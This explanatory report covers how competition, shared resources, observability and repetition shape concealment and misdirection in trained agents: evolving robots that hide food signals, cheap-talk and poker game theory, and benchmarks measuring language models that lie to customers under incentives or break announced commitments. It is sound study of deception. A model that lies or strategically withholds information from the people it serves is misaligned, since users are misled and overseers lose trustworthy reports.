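# How Competition, Shared Resources, Observability and Repetition Affect Concealment in Trained Agents

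## What concealment means here and how it is counted

Agents that learn or evolve together sometimes hide what they know or send misleading signals without being told to. Researchers have seen this in simulated robots, in programs that learn by trial and error, and in language models that negotiate or play games. How often it happens depends a good deal on whether one agent's gain is another's loss, whether the agents share a limited resource, what they can see of one another, and whether they will meet again. The evidence comes from fields that define "deception" differently and count different things, so this report defines its terms first.

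A forager that has found a patch of food can call another forager over. If it would rather eat alone, it can stay silent, call from an empty corner of the field so that the other goes there, or walk past the patch while the other is watching and come back later. Staying silent is *concealment*, which means withholding or suppressing information that another agent could use. The call from the empty corner and the walk past the patch are *misdirection*, which means using signals or actions that lead another agent towards a false belief or a worse choice. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of deception among learning agents, takes this distinction from a 1982 work by Whaley, who defined deception as either hiding reality or deliberately transmitting something false. The two categories can overlap, since a forager that walks past its patch is also hiding it.

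Silence may also not be enough, because a forager eating at a patch reveals it to anyone who can see. Biologists call such accidental giveaways *cues*, and reserve *signal* for traits and behaviour that evolved to regulate what others learn. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, start from this distinction. If a cue brings a crowd to the food, its producer is worse off, and selection can then turn the cue into something the animal (or robot) controls.

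### Deception with and without a plan

A signal is functionally deceptive if it evolved or was learned because it misleads others to the sender's benefit. The sender doesn't need to think about deceiving anyone. Bolas spiders, for example, lure male moths by giving off the scent of females (*A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*). For communication within a species, *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* gives three conditions: the signal belongs to the sender's normal repertoire, the sender gives it out of context so that the receiver is likely to misread it, and the receiver's usual response benefits the sender. An alarm call given near food with no predator in sight would qualify if the others fled and left the food to the caller, whatever the caller was thinking.

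*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* models deception using a few payoffs. A male gets 2 if he mates and 1 if he does not. A female gets 2 from a high-quality male, 0 from a low-quality one, and 1 if she declines. Sending the signal for high quality reduces a low-quality male's payoff more than a high-quality male's. In one stable outcome, high-quality males always send the signal and low-quality males sometimes do. Deception in this model consists only of how often low-quality males send the signal and the payoff that results.

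In the intentional sense, the deceiver must also intend the other to end up with a false belief. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, summarise philosophers' unresolved dispute over whether the definition should require this. The traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", includes honest mistakes, so some philosophers require intention. Others hold that one can deceive without believing one's own message to be false. Some also count letting a person continue to believe something false as deception. On that view, the silent forager deceives a companion who thinks the field is empty.

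*Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in wild mice, sets out four levels of deception proposed by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell. The first is a fixed appearance, such as a flower spot that looks like a female fly. The second is a fixed response to a trigger, such as freezing at the smell of a predator. The third is behaviour an animal learned because it was rewarded, which the animal performs deliberately but without intending to deceive. Only the fourth involves an intention to deceive. A program that learned from reward to keep quiet near food fits the third level reasonably well, but whether any artificial agent belongs at the fourth is an open question.

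Behaviour alone rarely shows whether an animal is taking another's perspective or acting from habit. Scrub jays will move their hidden food if another bird watched them hide it. Some researchers took this as a sign that jays can take another bird's perspective, while critics argued that the jays had learned a habit. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, find that neither side has enough evidence, because nobody knows what experience is enough to produce perspective taking or what its minimum criteria are.

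Researchers therefore measure what they can observe in each kind of agent. The robots of Mitri and colleagues ran on 11 inputs, 3 outputs and 33 connection weights. This leaves no obvious place for a plan, so only the functional sense applies to them. The same is largely true of most learned controllers, where a researcher can check whether a signal misled its receiver and whether the sender benefited. With a language model, a researcher can also ask questions beforehand to test its knowledge, let it write a private plan, and compare both with its later messages to others. This comparison provides evidence about intention, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis on language models in multi-agent settings, warns that the plan is also text the model generated and may not reflect the process behind the action.

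### Omission and fabrication

For classification, Shi defines deception as outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients, regardless of the system's mental state. Shi treats how purposeful the deception is as a separate matter of degree. At the "behavioural" end, the falsehood is a side effect of training. At the "strategic" end, there should be evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the recipient as serving that objective, and chooses its output for that reason. A chatbot might make the same false claim, that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it, because it lacks the facts, because it has learned to agree with people, or to keep the user engaged.

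Shi then sorts deception by mechanism. *Fabrication* is producing false content, *omission* is failing to provide relevant true information, and *pragmatic distortion* is misleading with technically true statements, through framing or selective emphasis. Omission is the closest to concealment, while the other two are forms of misdirection. All 50 benchmarks that Shi surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Few test omission because somebody has to specify what the agent should have said, which depends on what the listener needed. Most published figures on deception in language models therefore measure false statements, and a forager that stayed silent would pass nearly all of these tests.

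### What the task fixes

Whether the finder gains by hiding the patch depends first on the payoffs. With common interests, both foragers receive the same reward, so an honest call can only help. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so any food the newcomer eats comes out of the finder's share. Most situations are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the patch might feed both foragers, though less well than it would feed one, and over a season both might do better by telling each other about the food they find.

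The food is also a shared resource, meaning a stock or place that several agents use and that gets worse for each of them when it is crowded or overused. Observability is how much an agent can see of the others' situation, actions, messages and past conduct. A forager can hide a patch of food it finds in tall grass, but not one it finds on bare ground. Repeated interaction means that the foragers meet again, so one who was sent to an empty corner yesterday may ignore today's call.

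The agents also acquired their behaviour in different ways. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In artificial evolution, the experimenter scores every agent in a population, keeps the best, and builds the next generation from recombined and randomly altered copies of them. A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps. Often it has not been trained on the game being studied, so its behaviour there reflects its earlier training and the prompt.

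### Measuring information without reading minds

For simple signals, the cleanest measure asks how much an observer could learn from them. Mitri and colleagues gave their robots blue lamps and let them search for food. At each moment they divided a robot's view into four quarters, ranked these from most to least blue light, and noted which one contained the food. If *p* is the share of time the food spent in the quarter of a given rank, the observer's uncertainty is the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is greatest, at 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The information index is the proportion of that uncertainty which the light removes:

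*I* = (1.39 − *H*) / 1.39

The index runs from 0, where the light carries no information about the direction of the food, to 1, where it shows the direction perfectly. Even a clear link between the two can give a low value. If the food lies in the brightest quarter half the time, twice as often as chance would predict, and is equally likely to be in each of the other three quarters the rest of the time, the index is only about 0.10.

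The index has two weaknesses. First, the formula ignores which quarter is which, so a light that always shone away from the food would also score 1. A high value therefore does not prove honesty, although a low value does indicate concealment. Second, the index depends on how many robots are near the food as well as how often they light up. In one run the robots lit up a third less often near food, but the index did not change because more of them were standing there.

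### Counting lies

Studies of language agents usually measure concealment as lies per message. Shi compares each message with a log of what the sender itself has observed, drops the messages that nobody can verify, and calculates the share of the rest that are deceptive. Under this strict rule, an agent that passes on a true report about a place it never visited counts as fabricating.

A false statement may also come from ignorance, so *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks what the model knows. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, casts the model as a customer-service agent whose company would prefer not to give customers what it owes them. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer should get, and only the cases it answers correctly count toward the lie rate. The benchmark also separates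 lying under an incentive from lying on instruction, which mostly reflects obedience and skill. With a distrustful customer, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9% of cases when it had only an incentive to lie and in 88% when it was instructed to.

A lie rate also doesn't measure the effect of the lies. The 11 models that lied most under an incentive had a lie rate near 38% whether the simulated customer began trustful or wary, but about 18% of their lies succeeded with wary customers and 58% with trustful ones. Abdulhai and colleagues try to measure the effect directly with belief misalignment, which is how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are at the end of a conversation than at the start, averaged over the speaker's utterances. This is closer to what most people mean by being misled, but an omission that leaves a naive listener as ignorant as before adds nothing to the score.

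Nearly all these counts handle silence poorly, and the problem can be severe. Suppose two agents each make 50 finds that a partner could have used. Messages carry no penalty, and each concerns one find.

| | Talkative agent | Quiet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the partner could have used | 50 | 50 |
| Messages | 50 | 10 |
| False messages | 10 | 1 |
| Finds the agent kept silent about | 0 | 40 |
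| Lies per message | 20% | 10% |
| Lies per opportunity | 20% | 2% |
| Finds hidden or misreported | 20% | 82% |

When false messages are divided by messages sent, the quiet agent looks twice as honest. A common way to correct for differences in how much agents talk is to divide instead by opportunities, meaning every occasion on which the agent could have spoken. Here that makes the comparison more misleading, because the quiet agent now looks ten times as honest. Both measures count only false messages in the numerator, so they miss the 40 silences. Counting those silences requires knowing that the agent had something to report and that the partner could have used it.

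### Promises and plans

Some games make the agents announce a move before they make it. *Commitment breaking* is an action that differs from the announcement, so it can be recorded without a theory of belief. "Opportunity" has a narrower meaning in this setting. For each set of announcements, Shi compares what an agent would earn by keeping its word with the most it could earn by breaking it while the others keep theirs. If the agent would earn more by breaking its word, it has a profitable opportunity. Shi also records who gains, because breaking a commitment when nobody loses is a different problem from breaking one in a way that harms the group.

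Commitment breaking is a flawed measure of concealment because it includes changes of mind. In a game where one volunteer is enough, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sometimes offered to volunteer and then didn't. Shi interprets this as a reaction to seeing that others had also offered. The model's announcement had differed from its private plan in fewer than one in twenty of these cases.

Comparing plans with statements is the most informative measure available for language agents because it can detect deliberate silence. If an agent's private plan expresses an intention to withhold something and no message follows, Shi counts the round as premeditated. In the thesis's experiment with free conversation, most rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message. The scoring is easy to get wrong, however. Shi's first attempt, a keyword search of the plans, produced about 94% false positives. Using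 a language model as judge instead brought the figure below 5%. The method also works only if agents write down their intentions.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) uses a simpler measure, based on word counts. Its agents wrote public comments, which competitors could read, and private ones for their own later use. "Information hoarding" means revealing less in public than in private. A prompt to act strategically increased hoarding by less than one word. The design could not distinguish agents that were unwilling to deceive from agents that were unable to, and word counts are a rough guide to how much useful information a comment holds.

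### Why the rates do not share a scale

The measures disagree even on identical conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues scored four kinds of dialogue on several measures, each from 0 to 1, including the share of the speaker's utterances that were deceptive and belief misalignment, which reflects the listener's errors. A bargaining game had the largest share of deceptive utterances (0.40) but the lowest belief misalignment (0.36). Appeals for a charity had the highest misalignment (0.51), with a much smaller share of deceptive utterances (0.17). Human raters' judgements tracked belief misalignment more closely (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.67 for deceptive utterances), but these correlations are based on 20 people and 60 dialogues.

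Rates can have different denominators even within one piece of work. Shi contrasts a premeditation rate above 90% in the repeated games where agents broke their announcements most with a rate of 25% among competing agents who could talk freely. The first rate is a share of broken announcements, while the second is a share of all rounds, including honest ones. As a share of deceptive rounds, the second rate is 80%, so the gap is much smaller.

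Differences in lie rates between studies may partly reflect the rules of the games. An agent that must announce a move cannot stay silent, so it can conceal its intended move only by announcing a false one. If the same agent were allowed to stay silent, it might lie less often without being any more forthcoming. Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the researchers changed one feature of the task and kept the measure and the opportunities to speak the same.

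## Why conflicting interests make silence and false signals pay

A forager that calls a companion to its patch gives away something useful and usually pays for it, because the newcomer eats food the finder could have had. Let *b* be what the newcomer gains, *c* what the finder loses to crowding, and *w* the weight the finder puts on the newcomer's payoff relative to its own. As a rough rule, meant only as an illustration, the finder gains by revealing the patch if

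*w* × *b* > *c*

A designer can set how much each agent values the other's reward by giving it a share of that reward, so the agents don't need to be kind. Relatedness has a similar effect in evolving populations.

If a call would gain the newcomer 4 units of food and lose the finder 1, the finder will call only if *w* exceeds 0.25. A finder that counts only its own food has a weight of 0 and keeps quiet, although a call would leave the pair 3 units better off. If the find is zero-sum, *b* equals *c* and no weight below 1 is enough. If the patch is unlimited, *c* is 0 and any positive weight is enough. A purely selfish finder at an unlimited patch has no reason either to hide the food or to announce it.

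Sometimes the finder does better by making a false call than by staying silent. Suppose the newcomer has an even chance of finding the patch unaided, and a call from the wrong corner would keep it away and send it on a wasted trip that lowers its payoff by 1 unit. If the finder gives the newcomer's payoff weight *w*, an honest call is worth 4*w* − 1 to the finder, silence is worth half of that, and the false call is worth −*w*. The finder then does best by calling honestly when *w* is above 1/4, concealing the patch through silence when *w* is between 1/6 and 1/4, and misdirecting the newcomer with the false call when *w* is lower.

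All this assumes that the newcomer believes the call. A newcomer who knows the finder's payoffs has good reason not to, and that changes which calls benefit the finder.

### How much a free message can carry

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They looked for equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

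Suppose food is equally likely to be anywhere along a strip of field one kilometre long. A scout knows that the food is at distance θ from the western end and sends a message to its partner, who then walks to a point *y*. The partner wants to reach the food exactly, so its loss is (*y* − θ)². The scout wants the partner to stop a short distance *d* east of the food, out of the scout's way, so the scout's loss is (*y* − θ − *d*)². This distance, known as the bias, measures how far their interests conflict.

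Exact reports cannot last. If the bias is 50 metres and the partner believes the reports, a scout with food at 400 metres will report 450. A partner who expects this subtracts 50, which gives the scout a reason to add 100, and so on.

Vague reports can last. Suppose the scout reveals only which stretch of the field contains the food, and the partner walks to the middle of that stretch. At the boundary between two stretches the scout must be indifferent between the two reports, or it would misreport food lying just to one side. It is indifferent when its ideal point, *d* east of the boundary, lies exactly halfway between the two midpoints. As Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, each stretch must therefore be 4*d* longer than its western neighbour. If the westernmost stretch has length *L*, then *N* stretches fill the field when

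*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*d* = 1

Since *L* has to be positive, *N* stretches are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*d* is less than 1.

With a bias of 1/20 (50 metres), the scout can distinguish at most three stretches, because the value must be below 1 and three stretches give 0.6 while four give 1.2. The boundaries fall at 133 and 467 metres, and the partner walks to 67, 300 or 733 metres. With a bias of 1/4, even two stretches give exactly 1, so the scout's message conveys nothing and the partner walks to the middle of the field.

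| Bias | Most stretches the scout can distinguish | Cut in the partner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 7 | 96% |
| 50 metres | 3 | 81% |
| 100 metres | 2 | 63% |
| 250 metres or more | 1 | none |

The general theorem behind these numbers, that equilibria of this kind exist, is correct, but its original proof was flawed. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to some statements in the original proof and supplies a correct proof.

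In such an equilibrium, the scout's reports are all true, but they conceal where in the stretch the food lies, and the partner knows this. The concealment doesn't benefit the scout overall. Its expected loss is the partner's expected loss plus *d*², so both would prefer more precise reports. With a bias of 50 metres, a scout that could commit to exact reports would expect a loss of 0.0025, compared with 0.0184 with three stretches. But the scout would gain on each occasion by exaggerating if the partner believed it, so the partner doesn't believe exact reports, and the scout ends up worse off.

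Honesty also depends on the size of the smallest possible lie. If food can only be at points 250 metres apart, a scout with a bias of 50 metres would have to exaggerate by at least 250, which would send the partner much too far. With evenly spaced points, exact honesty is stable as long as the bias is no more than half the spacing. In Wolitzky's example, the points are a quarter of the field apart and the bias is 3/16, which is over the limit of 1/8. A scout with food at 0 would therefore report 1/4, reducing its loss from (3/16)² to (1/16)².

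Even partners with identical interests may fail to communicate. *Babbling*, in which messages are unrelated to the facts and listeners ignore them, is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph relating game theory to reinforcement learning, gives a minimal example. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds, and both players receive 1 if the receiver picks the matching action. Communicating raises each player's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, but if neither uses the channel, neither gains by starting alone. A lack of communication between trained agents is therefore only weak evidence that they are hiding something.

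### When silence gives the sender away

In a cheap-talk model, silence is just another message, and it means whatever the listener expects it to mean. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts this with older work in which agents can prove what they know, so they can withhold information but not lie about it.

Hiding information by staying silent is much harder when agents can prove what they know. Suppose scouts want others to think their patches are poor, and each can prove how rich its own patch is. The scout with the poorest patch proves it. Silence now suggests a richer patch, so the scout with the next poorest patch has a reason to prove its own. This continues until only the scout with the richest patch is silent, and listeners can infer that its patch is the richest. The inference depends on listeners knowing that the scout has something to show. If the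 scout might have found nothing, its silence is ambiguous and can still hide food.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Cheap talk helps neither side in a two-player zero-sum game. The newcomer can ignore the finder's call, so in equilibrium it does at least as well as it would with no call. The finder can babble, calling at random with each call as frequent as before, so that the calls carry no information. Because the finder has this option, the newcomer does no better in equilibrium than it would with no call. Every equilibrium therefore gives both players the same payoffs as babbling, as Wolitzky notes.

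For example, food might be in either of two corners of a field with equal probability. The finder knows which corner and wants to keep the food, while the newcomer has time to search only one. If the newcomer always searched the corner the finder called from, the finder would always call from the empty one. If the newcomer always searched the opposite corner, the finder would call from the one with the food. The only stable outcome is that the newcomer finds the food half the time, as it would by guessing.

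The result holds for strictly zero-sum payoffs, but not for every case in which two players rank the outcomes in opposite order. An agent with a fixed agenda may also still have reason to share some information honestly. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell either one and knows what each is worth to the buyer. The buyer will take at most one and has an alternative of unknown value. All three values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and both parties gain. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better because it doesn't care which one it sells.

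In a strictly zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by making its messages uninformative, but it still has to act in order to win. A forager has to eat, and a card player with a strong hand has to bet to win more than the minimum. Each such action tells the opponent something. A player that wants to hide information therefore has to choose its actions with that in mind, and it may earn less as a result, because the action that reveals least may not be the one that earns most.

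### Bluffing in a three-card game

Harold Kuhn solved a small game of this sort in *Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which adds nothing. If the first player bets, the second either calls by matching the bet or folds and gives up the pot. If the first player checks, the second can check too or bet, and the first must then call or fold in response to a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

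Some choices are obvious. Nobody should call with a jack, which always loses, or fold a king, which always wins. The hard decision belongs to a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding costs it 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if the first player has the jack and loses 2 if it has the king. If *p* is the probability of the jack, the two choices are equally good when

2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −1

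so *p* must be 1/4. For every bet with the jack there have to be three with the king. If the first player bets the jack with probability *a*, it must bet the king with probability 3*a*, and because no probability can exceed 1, *a* lies between 0 and 1/3.

Likewise, a second player holding the queen calls a third of the time, which makes betting the jack exactly as good for the first player as checking it. Either way, the first player loses 1 chip on average. Bluffing with the jack therefore gains nothing on that hand, but it helps the first player win more with the king, because a second player who expects some bets with the jack will sometimes call.

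In equilibrium the first player always checks the queen, and if the second player then bets, it calls with probability *a* + 1/3. That leaves a whole family of equilibria:

| | Jack: bets | King: bets | Queen: calls after checking | Average result per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | never | never | 1/3 of the time | −1/18 |
| *a* = 1/6 | 1/6 of the time | 1/2 of the time | 1/2 of the time | −1/18 |
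| *a* = 1/3 | 1/3 of the time | always | 2/3 of the time | −1/18 |

At one end of the range, the first player never bets a jack or a king, so checking reveals nothing about which of the two it holds. At the other end, it bets every king and also some jacks, so that a bet doesn't prove it has the king. Holding back the king is concealment, and betting the jack is misdirection. Against a competent opponent, the first player can replace one with the other without lowering its expected winnings.

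Giving up both increases the first player's losses. Suppose it bets every king and checks every jack and queen. An opponent who knows this folds to every bet, so the first player never wins more than one chip with a king. The opponent also knows that a check means a jack or a queen. Even if the first player then calls with the queen at the best possible rate (2/3 of the time), it loses 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice the equilibrium loss.

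### The dispute over whether a bluff is deception

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as shaping an opponent's expectations over time and then exploiting them. It calls the extra payoff from doing so the deception bonus. Play that follows a fixed, publicly known strategy is non-deceptive, even if the strategy involves chance. A poker bluff that is part of such a strategy therefore counts as unpredictable but not deceptive, although most players would call it a deception. Earlier researchers had also used the term more broadly, modelling deception as randomising, with Kuhn poker as an example.

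Kuhn poker supports them on one point. If the first player announces that it will bet every king and a third of its jacks, the second player can't use the announcement to win more than an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. When the second player holds the queen and sees a bet, it puts the chance of a jack at 1/4, which is correct over many hands.

On a single hand, however, a bluff is misdirection by any ordinary standard, because it moves a player's belief away from the truth and leads it to a worse choice. Before the bet, a player with the queen assigns a probability of 1/2 to its opponent having the jack. When an opponent with the jack bluffs, the player lowers that probability to 1/4 and folds the winning card two times in three.

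The announcement test also seems to permit too much when applied to reports. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from the theory of persuasion in which 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. Accurate investigations would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor instead commits in advance to an investigation that recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The probability of guilt given a recommendation is then exactly 1/2, so the judge convicts, and the conviction rate rises to 60%. Half of those convicted are innocent. The policy is fixed and public and the judge's beliefs are correct on average, yet three in seven innocent defendants receive a false report.

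So the disagreement is largely about whether to judge an agent's policy or its individual acts. A count of a trained agent's misleading signals should include bluffs, but it doesn't show whether the agent bluffs more than the game rewards against a fully informed opponent. The better test is whether it bluffs more than such an opponent would allow. In Kuhn poker, if the first player bets jacks more than a third as often as kings, an opponent holding the queen should call every time. If the opponent doesn't, it has a wrong idea of the first player's policy, and Ahmadi and colleagues would probably then call the bluffing deception too.

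### What equilibrium theory leaves open

Learning could stop at an equilibrium, but the theory doesn't establish that a learner will reach one, or which one it will reach if there are several. Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria, with bluffing rates for the jack ranging from zero to one third.

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let two simple reinforcement learners play the scout-and-partner game with each other for up to ten million rounds. Both started with arbitrary estimates and experimented less over time. They converged to equilibrium, and the sender's messages carried less information when the bias was larger. At intermediate levels of bias, the messages were as informative as the best or second-best equilibrium allows. These results are good support for Crawford and Sobel's model as a prediction about learning programs, but the model describes people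 poorly, since they tend to reveal more in such experiments than even the most informative equilibrium predicts.

The result can fail when only the sender learns. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) pairs a learning sender with a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and responds to it optimally. The paper proves that once the bias exceeds a small threshold, play never settles at any of the Crawford–Sobel equilibria. In its simulations, which used 21 possible states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, play cycled. Senders in the upper part of the range pooled on the same messages. Below that, the sender in each state learned to copy the message of a higher state, which left the lowest message almost unused. The receiver then treated that message as uninformative and responded with a middling action, so senders in middling states began using it and the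 upward copying started again.

The messages were more informative during this constant inflation than in the best equilibrium, and both sides earned more. The Crawford–Sobel bound applies to communication that has settled into an equilibrium, and the learners that Calvano and colleagues simulated exceeded it by never settling. Garrido-Merchán's description of the bound as "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed" is therefore true only in equilibrium. The simulated receiver had an unusual advantage, because it immediately interpreted each new exaggeration correctly. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver that lags behind the sender would get less information, but they haven't tested this.

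Learning can also produce vagueness without any conflict. When Calvano and colleagues set the bias to zero, the sender reached between 98% and 99.7% of the available benefit but never settled on revealing everything, even when it started out doing so. Because the sender occasionally sent random messages as it experimented, the receiver discounted each message somewhat and chose actions closer to the middle. The sender then exaggerated to compensate, and ended up sending the same messages for different states near the ends of the range. An experimenter who saw only these messages could easily mistake their vagueness for deliberate concealment.

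In zero-sum games, results also depend on when researchers measure the agents' strategies. Garrido-Merchán had two copies of a learning rule play rock-paper-scissors against each other. The rule, regret matching, favours actions that would have scored better in past rounds than those the player chose. After 20,000 rounds, each action's average share was within half a percentage point of the one-third equilibrium, but the strategies were still cycling. In Kuhn poker, a version of the rule for games with hidden cards brings the players' average strategies to equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that the strategy in use at a given moment is at equilibrium. A single saved copy of an agent may therefore bluff much more or much less than the agent did on average over its training.

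## Robots evolving around a crowded food source

Between 2007 and 2011, researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, published three experiments on small robots that competed for places at a food source and carried blue lamps visible to the other robots. In the main experiments, robots were neither penalized nor rewarded directly for lighting their lamps. Whether they used the lamps to help others or to hide depended on how the researchers chose which robots would reproduce, and on whether a robot's companions were copies of itself.

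Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed ten robots at random in a three-metre-square arena with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources gave off the same red light, visible from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the disc of paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Each trial lasted a minute, or 1,200 steps. A robot gained a point for every step at the food and lost one for every step at the poison.

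A robot could use another robot's lamp to avoid going to the wrong corner. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

A small neural network set the speeds of each robot's two tracks and switched its lamp on or off. The network's inputs were the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view, and whether the robot had just touched food or poison. The robot's genome encoded the strengths of the network's 30 connections, which were random in the first generation. The researchers evolved populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations in a simulation with realistic physics. They then loaded evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved the same way.

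### Relatives, strangers and selection

Floreano and colleagues compared two levels of relatedness, which in these experiments means the chance that the receiver of a signal is a genetic copy of its sender. Some colonies had ten clones (relatedness 1) and others had ten robots with different genomes (relatedness 0). The researchers also compared two ways of choosing parents. Under individual selection, the 200 robots with the highest scores out of 1,000 became the parents of the next generation. Under colony selection, every robot in the 20 colonies with the highest average scores became a parent, including the poor foragers. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, along with control runs with the lamps disabled.

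| | Colony selection | Individual selection |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Helpful signals, higher scores than without lamps | Helpful signals, higher scores than without lamps |
| Unrelated robots | Helpful signals, higher scores than without lamps | Light away from the food, lower scores than without lamps |

*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis on these experiments, reports that working lamps raised the average score by between 7% and 17% in the three treatments with helpful signals. Among unrelated robots under individual selection, they lowered it by 4.7%.

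Helpful signals took two forms. In 12 of the 20 runs with clones and colony selection, robots lit up near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling food led to scores about a third higher than signalling poison, yet none of these populations switched codes in the last 200 generations. Changing the signal without a matching change in response would have ruined the existing communication, so populations can keep the less effective code even when they have no conflict of interest.

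Either clones or colony selection was enough to produce helpful signals. This fits the earlier rule that a finder gains by revealing food if the newcomer's weighted benefit exceeds the finder's loss. A companion's points count fully for a clone because they share the same genes, and under colony selection because the colony's average treats everyone's points alike. They count for almost nothing for an unrelated robot selected on its own score.

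When the weight is relatedness, this is Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, which predicts when animals will help others to their own detriment. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes how the same laboratory tested the rule in a task without lamps. Robots could push small tokens to a nest alone or join others in pushing heavy ones. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which was best for their own scores, while related robots evolved to help with the heavy ones even though this lowered their own scores. The results matched the rule quantitatively.

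In all 20 runs with unrelated robots and individual selection, the robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. Surprisingly, in 17 of these runs they still drove towards blue light instead of avoiding it. Floreano and colleagues suggested that this attraction evolved in the early generations, when blue light was a good guide to food because robots lit up at random and gathered there. They suggested that later robots then exploited it. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this explanation.

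### How the light lost most of its value

To test this explanation, Mitri and colleagues first ran an experiment in which evolution could not control the lamps. Each lamp was lit at random half of the time. The robots soon evolved to find the food and stay there, which brought their lamps together. From the third generation onwards, blue light was stronger near the food than elsewhere in the arena. From the tenth, the robots drove towards the light, using it as a cue to find the food even though no robot was signalling.

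The team then let lamp use evolve in unrelated robots under individual selection. For three generations the robots still lit up at random, and the cue formed as before. The information index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, slightly above the 0.10 in the earlier example, where the food lay in the brightest quarter of a robot's view half the time.

By then, robots that lit up at the food were attracting competitors, and selection began to favour robots that stayed dark there. The index fell steadily between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or elsewhere in the arena.

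The robots' response to the light changed later than their use of the lamps. Their attraction to the light kept rising until about generation 36, although the light had been becoming less useful for some 20 generations. Attraction then fell until about generation 200. On a scale from −1 (always repelled) to 1 (always attracted), it averaged 0.06 from generation 36 onwards, compared with 0.2 in the experiment with random light.

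As the robots became less attracted to the light, concealing the food brought less benefit, because lighting up there drew fewer competitors. Mitri and colleagues found that selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when the robots were more attracted to the light, though the correlation was weak on average (0.13) and significant in only 11 of the 20 populations. Mutation kept producing robots that lit up at the food. After roughly 50 to 100 generations, selection and mutation balanced, and the light still carried a little information. The experiment mentioned earlier supports this account, because the team cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through and lighting near the food fell by a third.

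The robots still varied widely at this balance. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up for more than half of their time there. About a third of the robots avoided blue light, while another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. A researcher who tested only one robot could easily have mistaken a population that mostly concealed its food for an honest one.

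### Reliability rises with relatedness

*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) compared five levels of relatedness (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1) instead of two, enough to show whether honesty rises gradually. The team used groups of eight robots with room for six at the food, and individual selection throughout. To get intermediate levels, they mixed clones with other robots. For example, in a group with seven clones and one unrelated robot, a clone's signal reaches another copy of itself with probability 6/7, while the unrelated robot has no copies to reach. Seven of the eight robots are clones, so relatedness is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. The team evolved 30 populations at each level.

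They measured honesty with a reliability index, *R*. It uses the same formula as the information index but counts only the moments when a robot can see some blue light and has not yet reached the food. Suppose that at those moments the food lies in the brightest quarter of the robot's view 73% of the time and in each of the other quarters 9% of the time. The entropy is then 0.88, and

*R* = (1.39 − 0.88) / 1.39 = 0.37

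Now suppose the robot sees blue light only two thirds of the time, and the ranking of the quarters is arbitrary when it sees none. Over the whole search, the food then lies in the "brightest" quarter 57% of the time, and the information index is only 0.17. These invented figures are close to the averages Mitri measured in groups of clones, 0.36 for reliability and 0.16 for information. The gap between reliability and information matters for detecting concealment because a population that rarely lit up, but did so only at the food, could score high on reliability even though its members had no light to guide them most of the time.

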